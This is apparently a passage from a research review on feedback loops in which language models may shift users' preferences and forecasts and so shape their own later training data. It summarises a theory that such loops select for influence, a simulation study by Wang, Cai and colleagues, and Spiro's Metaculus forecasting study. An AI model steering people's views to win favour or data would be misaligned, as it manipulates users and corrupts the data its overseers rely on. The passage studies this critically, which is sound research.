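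The theory assumes that models change people's preferences. Some evidence supports this, including an experiment cited by Wei and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions. Once preferences follow the model, the more common output also gains because it is common, so the loop selects for influence. This last result was proved for a simplified model of users rather than observed in real ones.

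In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a similar loop using three real-world tasks. In such a loop, a model that serves one group of users badly might receive fewer queries from that group, and so have less data to improve from. The researchers simulated users' reactions because outsiders can't get companies' data on real ones. The loop increased what they call preference bias but decreased disparate bias.

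Wang and colleagues chose how users would react, so their experiments can't show whether real users would react that way. They studied bias, not whether a model improved its score by changing its data. To reduce the bias, they used a reward to choose which generated examples to keep for training.

### Have language models changed human forecasts?

If people copy their forecasts from language models, a model's errors could spread into human judgements, and from there into the data for later models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the first of these steps on Metaculus, a website where people forecast real events.

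Spiro first asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so people who consulted different models would often have made the same mistakes.

The main test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts. But both might simply have been approaching the truth, so Spiro separated the two effects:

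change in forecast = constant + a × (outcome − old forecast) + b × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The estimate for b was 0.023, meaning that a model forecast 50 percentage points above the community's would move the community's forecast up by about 1.2 points. The estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073.

The result is weak evidence that the models had no influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have detected it only about 23% of the time. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The models in the study did not exist in early 2023, so the test assumes that ChatGPT would have made similar forecasts at that time.

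Even a clear positive result would have been evidence only that models' outputs changed later data. The study didn't examine whether any model scored better because of those changes, or whether training had favoured such influence.

Spiro also compared the models' biases with the community's across five subject areas. The correlation was 0.87 on questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 on later questions. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, though five subject areas are too few to be confident about either correlation.
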